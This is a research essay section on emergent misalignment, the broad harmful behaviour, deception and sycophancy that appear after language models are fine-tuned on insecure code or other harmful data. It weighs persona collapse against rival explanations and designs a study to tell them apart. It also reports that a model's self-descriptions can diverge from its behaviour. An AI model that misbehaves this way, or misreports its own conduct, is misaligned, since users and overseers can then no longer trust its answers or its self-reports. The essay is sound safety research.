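Disagreement between the Assistant's self-description and its behaviour is also poor evidence of collapse. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found one direction of internal activity that tracked harmful behaviour and another that tracked self-assessment. The two were nearly at right angles in every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. Training could therefore change one and leave the other mostly unchanged, without damaging the model's ability to play characters.

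### What researchers have tried on misaligned models

The first version of Costa and Vicente's paper, from May 2026, suggested further tests using other questionnaires, role-play consistency and moral vignettes. The revised version added only another questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory. On this inventory, GPT-4o's characters chose the ends of the scale 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 27% after fine-tuning on secure code and 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

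The second questionnaire adds new traits to the matrix but no new method, because both use rating scales. It can't show whether the effect would appear without a rating scale.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given emergently misaligned models vignettes to answer in character, or tested whether they can sustain an assigned role over a long conversation. Vaugrante and colleagues came closest to using vignettes. They asked questions such as "When harm is a possible side effect of your actions ..." and offered a harmless and a harmful answer. But the models answered as themselves, and a question that mentions harm so openly is more like a questionnaire item than a story.

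In the largest recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which also concerns the Assistant, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. They also point out that each explanation of emergent misalignment rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

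### What the rival explanations predict

The table lists what each of five explanations predicts after harmful training, compared with harmless training. "Tested" means that researchers have relevant data, whether or not the prediction held. The other predictions are inferences from how each explanation is supposed to work.

| Explanation | In-character questionnaires | In-character vignettes | Long role-play | Neutral control task |
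|---|---|---|---|---|
| A darker character selected | Assigned characters change little (tested) | Choices change little (inference) | Characters hold at first, then fade towards a darker Assistant (inference) | No change (tested) |
| Persona-model collapse | Characters become harder to tell apart and less repeatable (partly tested) | Choices stop fitting the character (inference) | Characters contradict themselves and blend together (inference) | No change (tested) |
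| A habit of extreme answers | More ratings at the ends, with characters in much the same order (partly tested) | No change if there is no scale (inference) | No change (inference) | More extreme answers if the task needs graded ratings (inference) |
| General loss of ability | Invalid or confused ratings (partly tested) | The model misreads stories (inference) | Confusion with or without a persona (inference) | More errors (tested) |
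| More random sampling | Less repeatable ratings, with averages nearer the middle (tested) | Choices vary, but the most common one stays the same (inference) | Details vary more between runs (inference) | More varied answers where the model is unsure (partly tested) |

The questionnaire results suggest that some of these explanations are incomplete. The assigned characters' ratings changed a great deal, so a darker Assistant persona doesn't fully explain the results unless it affects every role the model plays.

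More random sampling doesn't fit the effect of insecure code either, because it would lower S, and S rose. Suppose a character who always answers 5 starts to give 5 only 70% of the time, with the other ratings equally likely. Its average falls to 4.1. The average of a character who always answered 0 would rise in the same way, so the characters' averages would move closer together and S would fall. More randomness does fit the results for secure code, where S changed little or fell while repeatability dropped. Costa and Vicente's multiple-choice test gives some evidence of added randomness, since GPT-4o's and Qwen3's answers differed from their earlier ones more often after both kinds of training.

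Loss of ability is also an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o, which kept nearly all of its accuracy on the multiple-choice test and gave the right number in all 300 trials of the lookup task. But a model with a strong habit of extreme ratings could still pass the lookup task, because the table supplies the answer. A better control would ask for a graded judgment with no persona, such as how crowded a half-full train is on a scale from 0 to 5. If harmful training pushed those answers to 0 and 5 as well, the polarization would have little to do with personas.

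Extreme answers may reflect a real trait rather than an artifact. Campbell and Fiske observed that one researcher may treat a willingness to take an extreme stand as a nuisance while another studies it as a trait. If a character has really become a zealot, its choices and statements should show it as well as its ratings.

Existing data could settle part of the question. The ratings used to calculate S and R show whether the characters stay in the same order, though S and R themselves don't. Researchers could check whether the characters who cared most about authority before the training still care most afterwards.

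### A study that could separate them

The study should start with a model that can still hold an ordinary conversation after fine-tuning, as GPT-4o could, and train some copies on harmful data and others on matched harmless data. Domingues and colleagues did this matching for 12 of their 13 datasets by keeping the prompts and training settings the same and changing only the answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) likewise defines emergent misalignment as the difference between models trained on insecure and secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe.

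The two datasets should also have the same format. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Another useful control is to present the same insecure code as material for a security course, which Nadaf notes removes most of the broad misalignment. If characters blurred just as much after training on that version, the apparent malice of the examples would not be the cause.

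*Training runs.* Each condition needs several runs to average out chance differences between them. Suppose the correlation between two instruments averages 0.62 after harmless training and 0.45 after harmful training, and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the difference is

0.08 × √(1/n + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs per condition. With one run each, the difference of 0.17 is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. With five runs each, it is 3.4.

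*Held-out personas.* Researchers should develop the tests on one set of characters and run the experiment on another. If they kept the characters and items that showed the clearest separation in the original model, part of that separation would be luck and would shrink after any training. The new set should include pairs who differ in only one trait, such as two nurses with opposite attitudes to authority, because a damaged model might still distinguish a nurse from a gangster.

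*Several instruments for the same traits.* Three traits would be enough for all of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, for example concern about harm, respect for authority and loyalty. The study would measure each of them in four ways:

- a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reversed items;
- vignettes in which the character chooses between two actions, shown in both orders;
- a conversation of at least 20 rounds, including ordinary requests, which people rate without knowing how the model was trained;
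- a recognition test, in which the model reads a reply and picks which of two characters wrote it.

Of the three instruments, only the questionnaire asks the model for a rating, so role-play or vignettes would add much more to it than a second questionnaire would. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) inadvertently illustrates this. It trained models to express assigned Big Five profiles, using two questionnaires among other data, then tested them on two new questionnaires. The scores correlated with the assigned levels at 0.97 to 0.99. But when two characters from one of the models talked to each other, human raters picked the one with more of the relevant trait only 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some pairs probably had similar levels, so 100% would be unrealistic. Still, the near-perfect correlations gave little idea of how visible the traits would be in conversation.

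*Analysis.* The most useful comparison is between the vignettes and the conversations, since neither uses a scale. In the earlier example, polarization turned four characters' ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 0, 5 and 5, but the old and new ratings still correlate at 0.89. A habit of extreme answers would therefore only slightly weaken the questionnaire's agreement with the other instruments, and it would not affect the agreement between vignettes and conversations. Collapse should weaken both the questionnaire's agreement with the other instruments and their agreement with each other.

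Randomness in a model's answers also weakens correlations, but averaging repeated answers can show whether it is the cause. Suppose two instruments would correlate at 0.80 without random error, and a single answer on each has a reliability of 0.5. The expected correlation is then 0.40. Averaging ten repetitions raises the reliability to 0.91 and the expected correlation to 0.73. If the correlation stays near 0.40 after averaging, random sampling isn't the reason. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) updates the matrix to correct for measurement error and adds a significance test for each requirement. This version works best with a large sample, which is easier to get here than in most of psychology because a model can play thousands of characters.

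Researchers also need to run every test on the original model. Its vignette answers may already depend on the order of the options, and it may already drift out of character during ordinary requests, so only a further decline could be due to the training.

### Results that would count against collapse

The clearest evidence against collapse would be characters who give extreme ratings but still differ from one another in their choices and conversations as much as they do after harmless training. S and R could then change as much as Costa and Vicente found, but the model would still have its characters, and the right conclusion would be that the training had changed how it uses a rating scale.

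Finding no difference is convincing only if the study could have detected one. Researchers should decide in advance how large a drop in the correlations would matter, say 0.10. With the variation assumed above, five runs per condition would give a margin of error of about 0.12, which is too wide to rule out such a drop. Ten runs would reduce it to about 0.08.

If role-play performance declined equally after harmful and harmless training, that would also count against collapse being part of emergent misalignment. The model might well have lost some ability to play characters, but ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to explain the loss.

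The recognition test would help with the harder case where the characters' behaviour does become more alike. If the model can still identify which of two similar characters wrote a reply, it has kept the distinction but stopped acting on it, which would count against collapse. This could happen if a darker Assistant affected every role, making both the nurse and the poet callous, while the model could still identify how each ought to behave. But recognising a character may be easier than playing one, so the test should be hard enough that the original model makes some mistakes.
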